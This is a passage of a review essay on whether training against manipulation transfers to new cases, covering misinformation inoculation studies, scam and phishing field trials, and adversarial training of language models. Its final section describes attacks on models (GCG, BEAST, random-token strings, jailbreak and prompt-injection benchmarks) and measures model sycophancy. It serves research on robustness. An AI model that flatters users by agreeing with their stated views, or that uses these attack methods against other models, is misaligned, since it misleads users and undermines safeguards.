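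These two values of d make the change in trust look more selective than it was. Trust in genuine news fell by 0.17 points on the scale and trust in misinformation by 0.35, so the fall for genuine news was about half as large, not about a quarter as it is when measured by d. The ratios differ because the misinformation ratings were averaged over seven posts and the genuine news ratings over two. An average over more posts varies less, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger d. For the same reason, the d of 0.37 for misinformation is higher than the value for any single post, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.27. The gap between the ratings of genuine and misleading posts better measures whether players had learned to tell them apart. It grew from 2.78 to 2.96 points, a d of only 0.10.

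The second experiment tested cross-protection by having 968 players judge the accuracy of true and false news headlines. The false headlines did not explicitly use any of the six techniques. Their ratings fell from 2.52 to 2.41 (d = 0.10), while ratings of true headlines stayed at 4.58. The gap between true and false headlines grew by 0.12 points (d = 0.08).

| Measure | Posts, nearly all using trained techniques | Headlines using none of them |
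|---|---|---|
| Fall in ratings of misinformation | 0.35 points (d = 0.37) | 0.11 points (d = 0.10) |
| Growth in the gap between true and false | 0.18 points (d = 0.10) | 0.12 points (d = 0.08) |

In the top row, protection seems to shrink greatly when the trained techniques are missing. It seems to shrink much less in the bottom row, but mainly because there was so little improvement to begin with.

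Neither experiment had a control group of people who did something else for 15 minutes. Ratings might have changed because players were judging posts for a second time, or because a game about fake news led them to guess what the researchers hoped to see. The players had also found the game themselves, and were mostly young and left-leaning. The two experiments are also hard to compare because players rated the reliability of posts in one and the accuracy of headlines in the other.

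The second experiment used two sets of headlines, A and B. About half the players rated set A before the game and set B afterwards, and the rest did the reverse. Ratings of false headlines fell by 0.26 points among players who began with A and did not fall among those who began with B. Much of this difference arose because the false headlines in set B seemed less believable from the start. The order made a larger difference for true headlines, whose ratings fell by 0.27 points in one order and rose by 0.32 in the other. Roozenbeek and colleagues also compared ratings of the same headlines from players who saw them before the game and players who saw them afterwards. Ratings of the false headlines were 0.25 points lower after the game for set A and no different for set B.

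Even a clear improvement on these headlines would have been ambiguous. When a false headline uses no recognisable trick, readers have to judge it by what they know about the world, and a concept of manipulation helps them little. A more direct experiment would teach people one technique, such as conspiracy theories, and test them on another, such as impersonation. Roozenbeek and colleagues call for this experiment.

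### Training on one technique and testing on another

Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, came close to it with six short videos. Three dealt with manipulation tactics: polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The polarisation video shows a made-up smear campaign against people who like pineapple on pizza. The other three dealt with fallacies: whataboutism (answering an accusation by pointing to someone else's misconduct), moving the goalposts (changing what counts as sufficient evidence after a challenge) and the straw man (distorting an opponent's position).

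In the first study, 1,583 British participants watched one of the tactic videos or a control video about freezer burn. In the second, 1,603 Americans watched one of the fallacy videos or the control. Everyone then rated how manipulative 12 social media posts were, including posts that used tactics or fallacies their video had not mentioned. Each manipulative post had a neutral counterpart on the same topic, and each participant saw only one of the two. The ratings form a small transfer matrix, which shows how each video affected judgments of the tactic or fallacy it taught and of the others.

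The researchers measured discernment as the average rating of manipulative posts minus that of neutral posts. The table shows how much each video improved discernment relative to the control video, as Cohen's d. These values come from separate groups of people, so they are not directly comparable with the before-and-after figures from Bad News.

| Video | Posts using the trained tactic or fallacy | Posts using the other two in the same study |
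|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.20 | Fake experts 0.22; no significant gain on conspiracy theories |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.17 (not significant) | No significant gain on either |
| Fake experts | 0.02 (not significant) | No significant gain on either |
| Whataboutism | 0.16 (not significant) | Moving the goalposts 0.25; no significant gain on straw man |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.04 (not significant) | Whataboutism 0.19; no significant gain on straw man |
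| Straw man | 0.23 | Whataboutism 0.37; moving the goalposts 0.23 |

Two of the six videos significantly improved discernment of what they taught, and five of the 12 tests on untaught tactics or fallacies showed a significant gain. Results on the taught material weren't clearly stronger, although they should have been if the videos had taught only specific patterns. The straw man video even prepared people for whataboutism better than the whataboutism video did.

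These results do not justify concluding that viewers had formed a general concept. A transfer ratio makes little sense when training fails on its own subject. For the goalposts video, it would be 0.19/0.04, or nearly 5. Biddlestone and colleagues also point out that a single post can contain several fallacies. Someone may move the goalposts to set up a straw man, so a video on one fallacy may cover part of another. All but one of the significant gains on untaught material came from the fallacy study, where such overlap seems especially likely. The direct effects also depend on the method of analysis. In statistical models that allowed for differences between individual posts, all the videos except the goalposts one improved discernment of their own subject, or five of the six.

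All six videos made people rate the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative. But the goalposts video raised ratings of neutral posts on its subject almost as much as ratings of manipulative ones (0.19 compared with 0.23), a sign of general suspicion. The fake experts video raised suspicion of neutral posts in the polarisation and conspiracy sets, and the polarisation video did so in the conspiracy set.

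Some of these false alarms may have been reasonable. One "neutral" conspiracy post said that the oil company Exxon had discovered the damage fossil fuels would do and then funded media narratives to distract from it. Biddlestone and colleagues concede that this is a true conspiracy theory. Another neutral post linked economic vulnerability to right-wing extremism and cited a UN report. Readers could find the link polarising, and viewers who had just learned to question credentials might well also distrust the citation.

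### The dispute over response bias

Much of the research on inoculation has the same ambiguity. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. They compared hits with false alarms at every threshold. Where the true and false items were comparable, they found that the games shifted response bias but did not improve discrimination.

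Among inoculation researchers, Roozenbeek and colleagues have replied that a small loss of trust in genuine news is no great concern if trust in misinformation falls by more. They note that players still rated genuine news well up the scale, and that relying on a single source is unwise in any case. This is a fair argument about whether the side effect matters, but it doesn't establish that players got better at telling genuine news from misinformation. The evidence for that is the small growth in the gap between the two ratings.

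Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the test itself may encourage false alarms, because participants paid to look for manipulation may find it where there is none. That could inflate suspicion in every group. However, the control group, which watched a video about freezer burn, did the same paid task, so payment alone cannot explain why people rated neutral posts as more manipulative after some of the other videos than after the control video.

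Pooled results are more favourable to inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation made misinformation less credible to participants (d = 0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20), whereas general suspicion would be expected to make both less credible. Participants also got better at telling the two apart (d = 0.20).

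The rise in credibility ratings for real information may have little to do with recognising manipulation. The studies varied enormously, and the rise was stronger in those on climate change. Inoculations on that topic often tell people the correct fact, such as how many climate scientists agree, along with the trick used to obscure it. People may then rate the fact as more credible because they have just read it. The estimate for discernment also comes from only 12 of the 42 studies. Only two of these measured discernment for health misinformation, and their gain of 0.06 was not significant.

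Simchon and colleagues (2025) addressed the dispute with a meta-analysis based on signal detection theory. They found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. This contradicts the claim that inoculation in general only makes people more suspicious, but it is compatible with the reanalysis of the two games, because average discrimination across many programmes can improve even if some of them only increase suspicion.

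Part of the disagreement comes from two standards of success: recognising manipulation and telling true news from false. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) report five studies with 7,286 participants. They used headlines based on true and false news and varied whether each contained emotional manipulation. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Combining inoculation with a prompt to think about accuracy did help them tell the two apart, mainly because they believed more of the true headlines.

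Manipulative wording and falsehood are different properties, since both true and false stories can be written in lurid or sober language. A test of true and false headlines will therefore not show that a person has learned to spot lurid language unless the false headlines are also more lurid. People who start to think harder about accuracy may also do better on such a test without having learned anything about manipulation.

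### Memory, boosters and unfamiliar posts

Most of the studies that Lu and colleagues pooled measured the effect immediately after training. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants in total. The researchers compared a text about one piece of climate misinformation, the Bad News game and a video about emotional language.

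The text warned readers about a misleading petition that suggests climate scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. People who saw the petition without reading the text first lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80%. Those who had read it raised theirs from 85% to 92%. The text's effect relative to the control group was 0.74 on the same day, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

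Bad News started at a similar level, with an effect of 0.78 against a control group. After nine days the effect was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant, and after 29 days there was no significant effect even among people who had played a shorter booster version in between. The study had lost many participants by then, so it may have missed a small remaining effect. The control group makes it unlikely that the immediate effect came from rating posts twice. But this outcome measured only how reliable people found misleading posts, so it can't show whether they got better at telling misleading posts from reliable ones or became more suspicious of posts in general.

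The video experiments included neutral versions of the manipulative posts. Discernment improved by 0.30 immediately after the video, and in the last experiment the effect was still 0.23 after 29 days. Repeating the video as a booster after nine days left the effect at 0.25, and a booster video that only warned of the threat left it at 0.26. A booster video that explained again how to spot emotional language, without the warning, raised it to 0.44.

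Across the experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. This correlation doesn't establish that memory causes resistance, because attentive participants may be better at both remembering the lesson and judging posts. The boosters provide some experimental support for the role of memory, since repeating the content improved memory while the threat video improved neither memory nor motivation. McGuire had given motivation a larger role because he thought it led people to look for new defences.

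Maertens and colleagues also found no sign of the initial growth in resistance that McGuire predicted. Resistance faded fastest at first, much as ordinary memories do. McGuire's idea concerned new arguments against an established belief, so this is an imperfect test of it. The climate experiment resembles McGuire's design most closely, but its attack repeated the misinformation that the text had refuted.

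In the game and video experiments, people judged posts that had not appeared in the lesson. Maertens and colleagues treat their success as cross-protection and as evidence that people can apply what they remember to new material. But after a video about emotional language, a new post that uses emotional language tests only near transfer. The researchers also describe protection against a range of other techniques, but the overall discernment score combines all the posts, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from posts that used techniques the video did not teach.

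One proposed explanation for why the climate text's effect lasted longer than the game's is that people can easily remember a lesson about one petition and recognise the petition when they see it. A lesson about techniques covers far more cases, but people must first notice that an unfamiliar post uses one of those techniques.

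## Field studies of people trained against scams and phishing

Participants in a laboratory experiment know they are being studied, and the questions often prompt them to look for manipulation. Real scams arrive unannounced, sometimes months after the last warning, while the target is thinking about something else. To reproduce these conditions, researchers and employers stage mock attacks on unsuspecting people and record how they respond. Other studies fall between the laboratory and the field because they question people online but use real scams as test material or wait weeks or months before testing.

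### Warnings about the same scam and a different one

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes an early field experiment by AARP, an American organisation for older people. Volunteers phoned people whose names were on fraudsters' call sheets that the FBI had seized. They reached 119 people and either warned them about telemarketing fraud or asked them about television shows. Within five days, the same people received a call with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less susceptible to it.

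Scheibe and colleagues (2014) extended this design to vary the distance of transfer. They studied 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers from an AARP call centre warned some about the scam they would later encounter and others about a different scam. They asked a control group about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer phoned with a mock scam. The participants had not agreed to take part in a study, so they had no reason to expect a test.

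The caller, a research assistant, told participants that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number at once, but the research assistant only asked people to accept a package containing information and an invoice. The researchers sorted the responses into unequivocal acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal and unequivocal refusal.

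Both warnings made unequivocal acceptance less common. The same-scam warning also led to more unequivocal refusals, whereas the different-scam warning led to more sceptical acceptances, in which people had doubts but still agreed to receive the package. Some protection therefore transferred to a scam the warning had not described, but it was weaker. The sceptical accepters' doubts might have stopped them from paying the invoice, but the experiment ended with the phone call.

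The same-scam warning worked only at the two-week delay, while the different-scam warning still worked after four weeks. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, cite the experiment as evidence that warnings work particularly well when they match the scam, which fits the results for refusals. The results for the two delays instead fit the reading of a committee convened by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which cites the experiment as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details.

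The gist explanation is incomplete, because people who heard the same-scam warning also learned that strangers may call to defraud them. If that gist protected the other warned group after four weeks, it should have protected them too. The result may also be partly chance. The three groups and two delays left only about 150 people in each combination, if they were of equal size, and a pattern this surprising needs a replication. The experiment also did not compare specific with general advice, since both warnings described particular scams. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) states that no study has directly tested which kind works better.

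General suspicion could explain much of the protection against the different scam. The researchers made no genuine calls, so they couldn't distinguish people who distrusted every stranger on the phone from people who understood how fraud works. But the same-scam warning produced more flat refusals, which suspicion alone doesn't explain unless that warning was also more alarming. At least some of its benefit probably came from people recognising the particular scam.

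### Short lessons about investment fraud

In May 2019, Burke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson explained five techniques of investment fraud: promising enormous returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving something away so that the target feels obliged. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in three opportunities, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two were adapted from real fraudulent pitches and used several of the techniques. The third was a genuine offer, taken word for word from a large brokerage firm.

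Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got a reminder in the other format (text for video viewers, video for readers). Six months after the first lesson, everyone rated the same pitches again, plus two new fraudulent ones and one new legitimate one.

| Time and group | Fraudulent pitches | Legitimate pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, no lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Immediately, text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
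| Immediately, video | 3.21 | 4.80 |
| After six months, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| After six months, one lesson | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| After six months, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Right after reading the text, people's interest in the fraudulent pitches was 2.38 points lower than the control group's, and their interest in the legitimate one was 0.63 points lower. For the video, the differences were 2.20 and 0.34. Both lessons made people much warier of the frauds and somewhat warier of investing in general. People without a lesson preferred the fraudulent pitches to the legitimate one.

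Six months later, a single lesson no longer had a detectable effect. People who had received the reminder were still less interested in the fraudulent pitches than the control group was, while the difference for legitimate pitches was small and not significant. Even the reminder group was still more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers. This group had seen its last lesson three months before the test, while people who had one lesson had seen it six months before. The effect of a second lesson may therefore last longer than that of a first, or the effect of any lesson may last three months but not six.

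These tests took place long after the training but were near to it in content, because the fraudulent pitches used techniques covered in the lesson. The results were similar for the new pitches alone, so people had not just memorised the old ones. But they could have succeeded by checking for the five warning signs, without understanding fraud more broadly. A stricter test would include a fraudulent pitch that relied on another method, and an honest one with a real deadline or a free gift.

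The reminder mainly helped people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. Among the third with the lowest cognitive ability, those who had only read the text put the chance of losing money on the frauds 5.9 percentage points lower than the control group did. All of these answers were about hypothetical investments, which people may approach more calmly than a persistent salesperson on the phone.

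### Practice on simulated emails

Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, studied imposter scams in which fraudsters pose as the Social Security Administration, which runs the American public pension system. They assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four short online programmes. Three consisted only of reading: advice on spotting imposters, the agency's existing warnings, or, as a control, a text on internet addiction. In the fourth, people practised on simulated emails, some fake and some copied from genuine ones.

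*People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes an exercise in which participants judged whether emails were genuine. One genuine email included the question "Need a replacement card?", while a fake from socialsecurity.org invited the reader to review a statement (the Social Security Administration's real address is ssa.gov). Participants could inspect the sender and the links before deciding, then learned whether they were right and received tips for the next email. The exercise took less than five minutes and was the only programme that improved people's ability to recognise scams in a test days later.

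The test closely resembled the training, since both involved telling genuine messages from trusted organisations apart from fake ones. People who had practised may have benefited from knowing the task as well as from knowing more about scams. The researchers also said it was unclear whether the exercise would work as well with text messages, which would be a small change in modality under Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy.

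In *What does trust have to do with it?*, DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2024) followed this up by using real and fake messages from government agencies and retailers to test whether training made people mistrust the real ones. *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that it did not, and that trained people opened fewer suspicious links. This is better evidence than most field studies provide that trained people can tell real messages from fake ones. However, the benefit declined after two weeks, much sooner than the longest gap that Scheibe and colleagues tested.

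### Phishing simulations at work

Many employers use embedded training, in which staff receive simulated phishing emails and anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues evaluated it in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), using data on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, employees received one simulated email a month from a set of ten. The organisation had randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, who saw only an error page after clicking.

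The training page was either static or interactive, and either generic or contextual. Contextual pages pointed out the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for. No version was consistently best. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. After adjusting for the emails used and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimated that the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training.

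The lure, the story an email uses to get a click, mattered far more. Across all employees, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about a change in vacation policy. The table shows seven of the ten lures, with the average of the four trained groups in the third column.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
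| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.3 |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% | 2.2 |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 |

Training helped slightly more against the dress code email than against the login account email when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds its effect was eight times as large on the login email as on the dress code email (1.14 compared with 0.14). The log-odds result could mean that employees learned little beyond the standard phishing patterns, since an account warning is a textbook phishing email. But training did not help against the password email, which is just as typical, perhaps because so few people clicked on it in the first place. The lures also differ in how interesting,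 plausible and urgent they are, so it is hard to tell whether training failed against a lure because it was unfamiliar or because it was persuasive.

Such large differences in click rates between emails can easily be mistaken for learning. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June could see clicks fall by over 90% even if its employees had learned nothing. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reported falling failure rates without an untrained control group.

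The small average effect doesn't mean that people cannot learn to spot phishing, because many people in the "trained" groups received little or no training. Employees saw the training only after clicking, and about 10% clicked in a typical month. Many were therefore still untrained when the next email arrived, although 56% of all employees had clicked at least once by the end. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions.

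Among people who received interactive training, those who completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing later. For static training, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds. These associations may not be causal. Conscientious employees may be more likely to finish an interactive exercise, and only people who keep clicking on phishing emails can complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues think selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have affected both formats similarly.

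The organisation also required a security course every year. Employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier. If the course had provided strong protection that faded with time, the two groups should have differed. This comparison would not show a benefit that was equally small or equally lasting for everyone.

Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich had already found a worse result in a trial with 14,000 employees of a large company. According to Ho and colleagues, employees received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months, and those assigned to embedded training, a static page with an optional exercise, failed more often than those who received no training. In a later, smaller study, Lain and colleagues found that training slightly reduced failures, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again.

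Those warning emails don't teach anyone how to recognise a forged sender or a false deadline, so if they work as well as training, most of the benefit of training may come from remembering that phishing exists. A reminder could make people examine each email more carefully, which would help them use what they already know, or it could make them avoid links in general. To tell these apart, employers would have to measure how often staff ignore or report genuine emails. UC San Diego Health's data covered only the simulated attacks and the training.

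### Influence principles and genuine emails

A lesson on the persuasion techniques that phishing emails share might transfer better than advice about links and logos. Sharevski and Jachim (2022), in *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, tested this with Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa explained six principles of influence to 40 people: authority, commitment (the wish to stay consistent with an earlier stance), liking, reciprocation, scarcity and social proof (following what others do). Another 40 received conventional facts and advice, and 40 received nothing. All 120 then classified 28 emails in an online survey, with one phishing email and one genuine email for each of 14 principles or combinations of principles.

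The groups differed significantly on five of the 14 phishing emails.

| Principle in the phishing email | No training | Facts and advice | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60% | 68% | 87% |
| Authority and scarcity | 68% | 72% | 90% |
| Commitment | 56% | 90% | 92% |
| Commitment and liking | 62% | 67% | 88% |
| Scarcity and liking | 59% | 63% | 87% |

Alexa had also explained reciprocation and social proof, but the groups did not differ significantly on emails that used them. Each principle was tested with only one phishing email, so it is impossible to tell whether people failed to learn the principle or the email was unusually easy or hard. In some cases all three groups already did well. The five gains are also uncertain, because some differences are likely to appear significant by chance in 14 separate tests. Only the result for commitment would remain significant after a standard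 correction for multiple tests, and the conventional advice worked about as well as Alexa for that principle.

Some participants who answered correctly gave reasons that came from their knowledge of the world, not from anything Alexa had said about influence. One Alexa-trained participant rejected a message from a university's financial aid office because the relief law it cited "bails local governments, not universities". Others doubted an offer of a report from a public health agency because the agency already publishes its figures for free. Another person did apply the lesson, but to a genuine email from a mayor's office, and concluded that it must be phishing because it invoked authority.

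That participant overextended the lesson in Kaminske's sense. Sagarin and colleagues avoided this problem in their advertising lesson by teaching people to tell legitimate authorities from false ones. Sharevski and Jachim also conclude that future training should include genuine emails that use the same principles.

People in all three groups wrongly flagged genuine emails, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they judged them. This is evidence against the training having made people much more suspicious, but with only 40 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate increase. Asking participants after every email whether it was phishing may also have encouraged false alarms in every group.

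### Knowing about a scam and still falling for it

Many scam victims already know the method used on them but don't recognise it at the time. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had already known the method that deceived them, yet 67.4% had not considered at the time that it might be a scam. The survey covered only victims, so it doesn't show whether knowing the method lowers the risk.

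Daiku and colleagues reproduced this in an online experiment with 162 participants. They made up a "black background effect", in which white text on black supposedly makes readers gullible. Some participants read about it in a questionnaire, which warned that con artists exploit it. Everyone later saw an advertisement for bottled water in white text on black. Half read the advertisement carefully, and the rest did arithmetic while reading it. Participants rated how manipulative the advertiser seemed on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating from 4.20 to 5.01 among careful readers, but only from 4.35 to 4.47 among distracted ones.

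Afterwards, 96% of the people who had received the warning recognised the name of the effect in a list, so the distracted readers had not simply forgotten it. The advertisement also used exactly the trick they had read about. In the terms of the review *Transfer*, they failed to notice that their knowledge was relevant. A scammer who frightens or rushes a target may cause the same failure. Trained people who fall for an unfamiliar scam may lack a general concept, or they may have one and not apply it. Researchers could test this by stopping some participants partway through the call and asking whether it might be a scam.

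Warning people about an attack in advance does not always keep them alert. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 university participants that they would receive a scam phone call within three months, then called them with one of 27 scripts, and many were still deceived. The FTC committee describes another experiment in which people received a leaflet about fake technical support calls and an ID holder with a further warning. Two weeks later, a staged caller asked them to enter a number from the back of that ID, and more than half did.

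Warnings sent to large numbers of people have had mixed results. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking portal to warn customers over 40 about callers who pose as the bank, the police or the tax authorities. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers and found that the warning had no significant effect, although 149 of the frauds took place by phone, much like those it described. Some customers may never have read the warning. One of the bank's fraud experts also found it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank.

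Letters to people who had already lost money to mail scams were more successful. In *A fraud awareness mail campaign*, researchers randomly assigned past victims to receive one letter from the US Postal Inspection Service, the same letter followed by five further mailings, or nothing. For four months, inspectors collected the return addresses on mail they had intercepted on its way to fraudsters, and the researchers checked which participants had responded to a scam again. The letters significantly reduced repeat victimisation. This measure records people's responses to real scams, but not how much money they lost, because inspectors had stopped the mail. It also counts people who stopped answering any unsolicited mail as successes, even if they threw away honest appeals too.

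## Adversarial training compared across language model sizes

In the investment fraud study by Burke and colleagues, the reminder mainly helped people with higher cognitive ability. More able learners may also apply a lesson to a wider range of situations. Researchers cannot assign ability to people, but they can give much the same training to language models of very different sizes. They measure size by counting parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and larger models are generally more capable. If only a capable learner can form a general concept of manipulation, resistance should transfer further in larger models.

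Larger models might resist attacks better before adversarial training, learn resistance from fewer examples, or transfer it to attacks less like those examples. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the one about transfer bears directly on whether larger models learn a general concept. A large model could start out resistant and learn quickly, yet still learn only the patterns in its training examples.

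### How Howe and colleagues varied model size

Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) began the most direct test of all three claims in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with the same procedure, so differences between them come mainly from size. The enlarged version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), covers Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion.

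The researchers turned the models into classifiers that choose between two labels. The six tasks were to tell spam from ordinary email, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, check whether two passwords match, pick the longer of two words, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and pick the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. An attack succeeds when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This makes success unambiguous, so the study avoids the judging errors that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

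All three attacks insert a short string of tokens into the text:

- RandomToken tries random strings until one works or its budget runs out.
- GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, improves a string step by step, using calculations inside the model to find promising changes.
- BEAST builds a string one token at a time from the suggestions of a language model. With the settings in this study, it is faster and weaker than GCG.

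Training followed the usual loop, but each round takes more computation on a larger model, so Howe and colleagues used fewer rounds for larger models to keep total computation similar across sizes. The largest Pythia model had five rounds of training against GCG and the smallest had 60. The researchers also increased GCG from 8 to 64 steps per attack during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding.

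### Resistance before adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger Pythia models tended to be harder to attack, but the trend was weak and irregular. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues repeated the test with slightly earlier copies of the same models and with different random starting points. These changes affected resistance at least as much as a tenfold difference in size. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps.

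Studies of chatbots have also found no dependable benefit from larger size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not predict resistance to jailbreaks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against models that carry out tasks, found no consistent relation between size and resistance either.

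The type of attack matters more than model size. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), increasing Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters strongly protected them from GCG, an attack that requires a lot of computation, but hardly protected them from JailBroken, a set of prompts that requires little. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that use meaningful text, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive. The correlation between size and attack success was 0.44 for AutoDAN and 0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

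Many of these comparisons use released chatbots, which may differ in safety training as well as size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) offers a closer comparison of three reward models, which score other models' replies and had apparently received no adversarial training. Inserted sentences fooled larger models more often, but the middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most resistant to attack.

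### Fewer examples but more computation

The evidence that larger models need fewer examples is much stronger. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from Howe and colleagues after registering a plan for the analysis. The main analysis covers eight Pythia models trained on the spam task, with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures how much training each model needed before GCG's success rate fell to 10% and stayed there. For a model with N parameters, the results were approximately

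training examples needed ∝ N^−0.42

computation needed ∝ N^0.60

A model ten times as large needed about 38% as many examples but four times as much computation, because each example took more computation to process and attack. As a share of pretraining computation, adversarial training fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The small models trained for more rounds than the large ones, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have made them look less efficient than they are. Canale could check this only on the four smallest models, which shared one schedule. Among those models, the exponent for computation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the different schedules affected the result.

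The effect of adversarial training also depends on size in other kinds of model. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the large versions of two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, gained more from adversarial training than smaller models. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for documents, and found a regular relation between size and resistance only after adversarial training.

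A model that needs fewer examples does not necessarily end up more resistant. In the 2024 version of the study by Howe and colleagues, small models seemed to level off at a lower resistance than large ones. In the 2025 version, which gave the small models more training, the GCG attack's success rate fell below 5% at every size. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

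In Canale's second experiment, larger models were more easily swayed before training but no harder to correct. The experiment measured sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with whatever view the user has stated, in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, agreement rose with size from 61% to 96%. The number of examples needed to correct the sycophancy stayed roughly level up to 7 billion parameters and fell at 14 and 32 billion.

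Training against sycophancy also transferred poorly to other problems. It changed the rates of false answers and of risky answers about topics such as seeking power by no more than two percentage points, but training on truthfulness reduced the risky answers by 16 points on average.

### Transfer to other attacks

Howe and colleagues tested transfer by changing the strength of the attack, the way it searches for a string, or the position of the string in the text.

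| Training attack | Test attack | Transfer | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | At every size | Similar rates of improvement |
| GCG | BEAST | Strong at every size | No advantage for larger models |
| RandomToken | GCG | Partial | Small models gained more |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Varied with size | Large models kept most of their resistance, small ones less |
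| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the front | Not reliable at any size | No size succeeded |

Resistance to BEAST rose in proportion to resistance to GCG. Large models that resisted BEAST better did so because they had learned to resist GCG better. Their transfer ratio, the share of learned resistance that carried over, was no higher.

A less expected result was that training on random strings cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. The rate against larger models started lower and fell less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so just training on many odd endings helps them. On this account, larger models already handle such endings and need more sophisticated attacks to learn anything new. The experiment did not examine these cues, so this remains a conjecture.

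Part of the difference could come from the models' starting points, since a high attack success rate has more room to fall. A drop from 95% to 75% is a change of 1.85 in log-odds. A model that started at 50% would have to fall to about 14% to match it. But a lack of room cannot explain why larger models did not become highly resistant. In Canale's reanalysis of Pythia models trained on random strings, GCG's lowest success rates on four tasks were between 15% and 35%. Training directly on GCG brought its success rate below 5% for models of all sizes.

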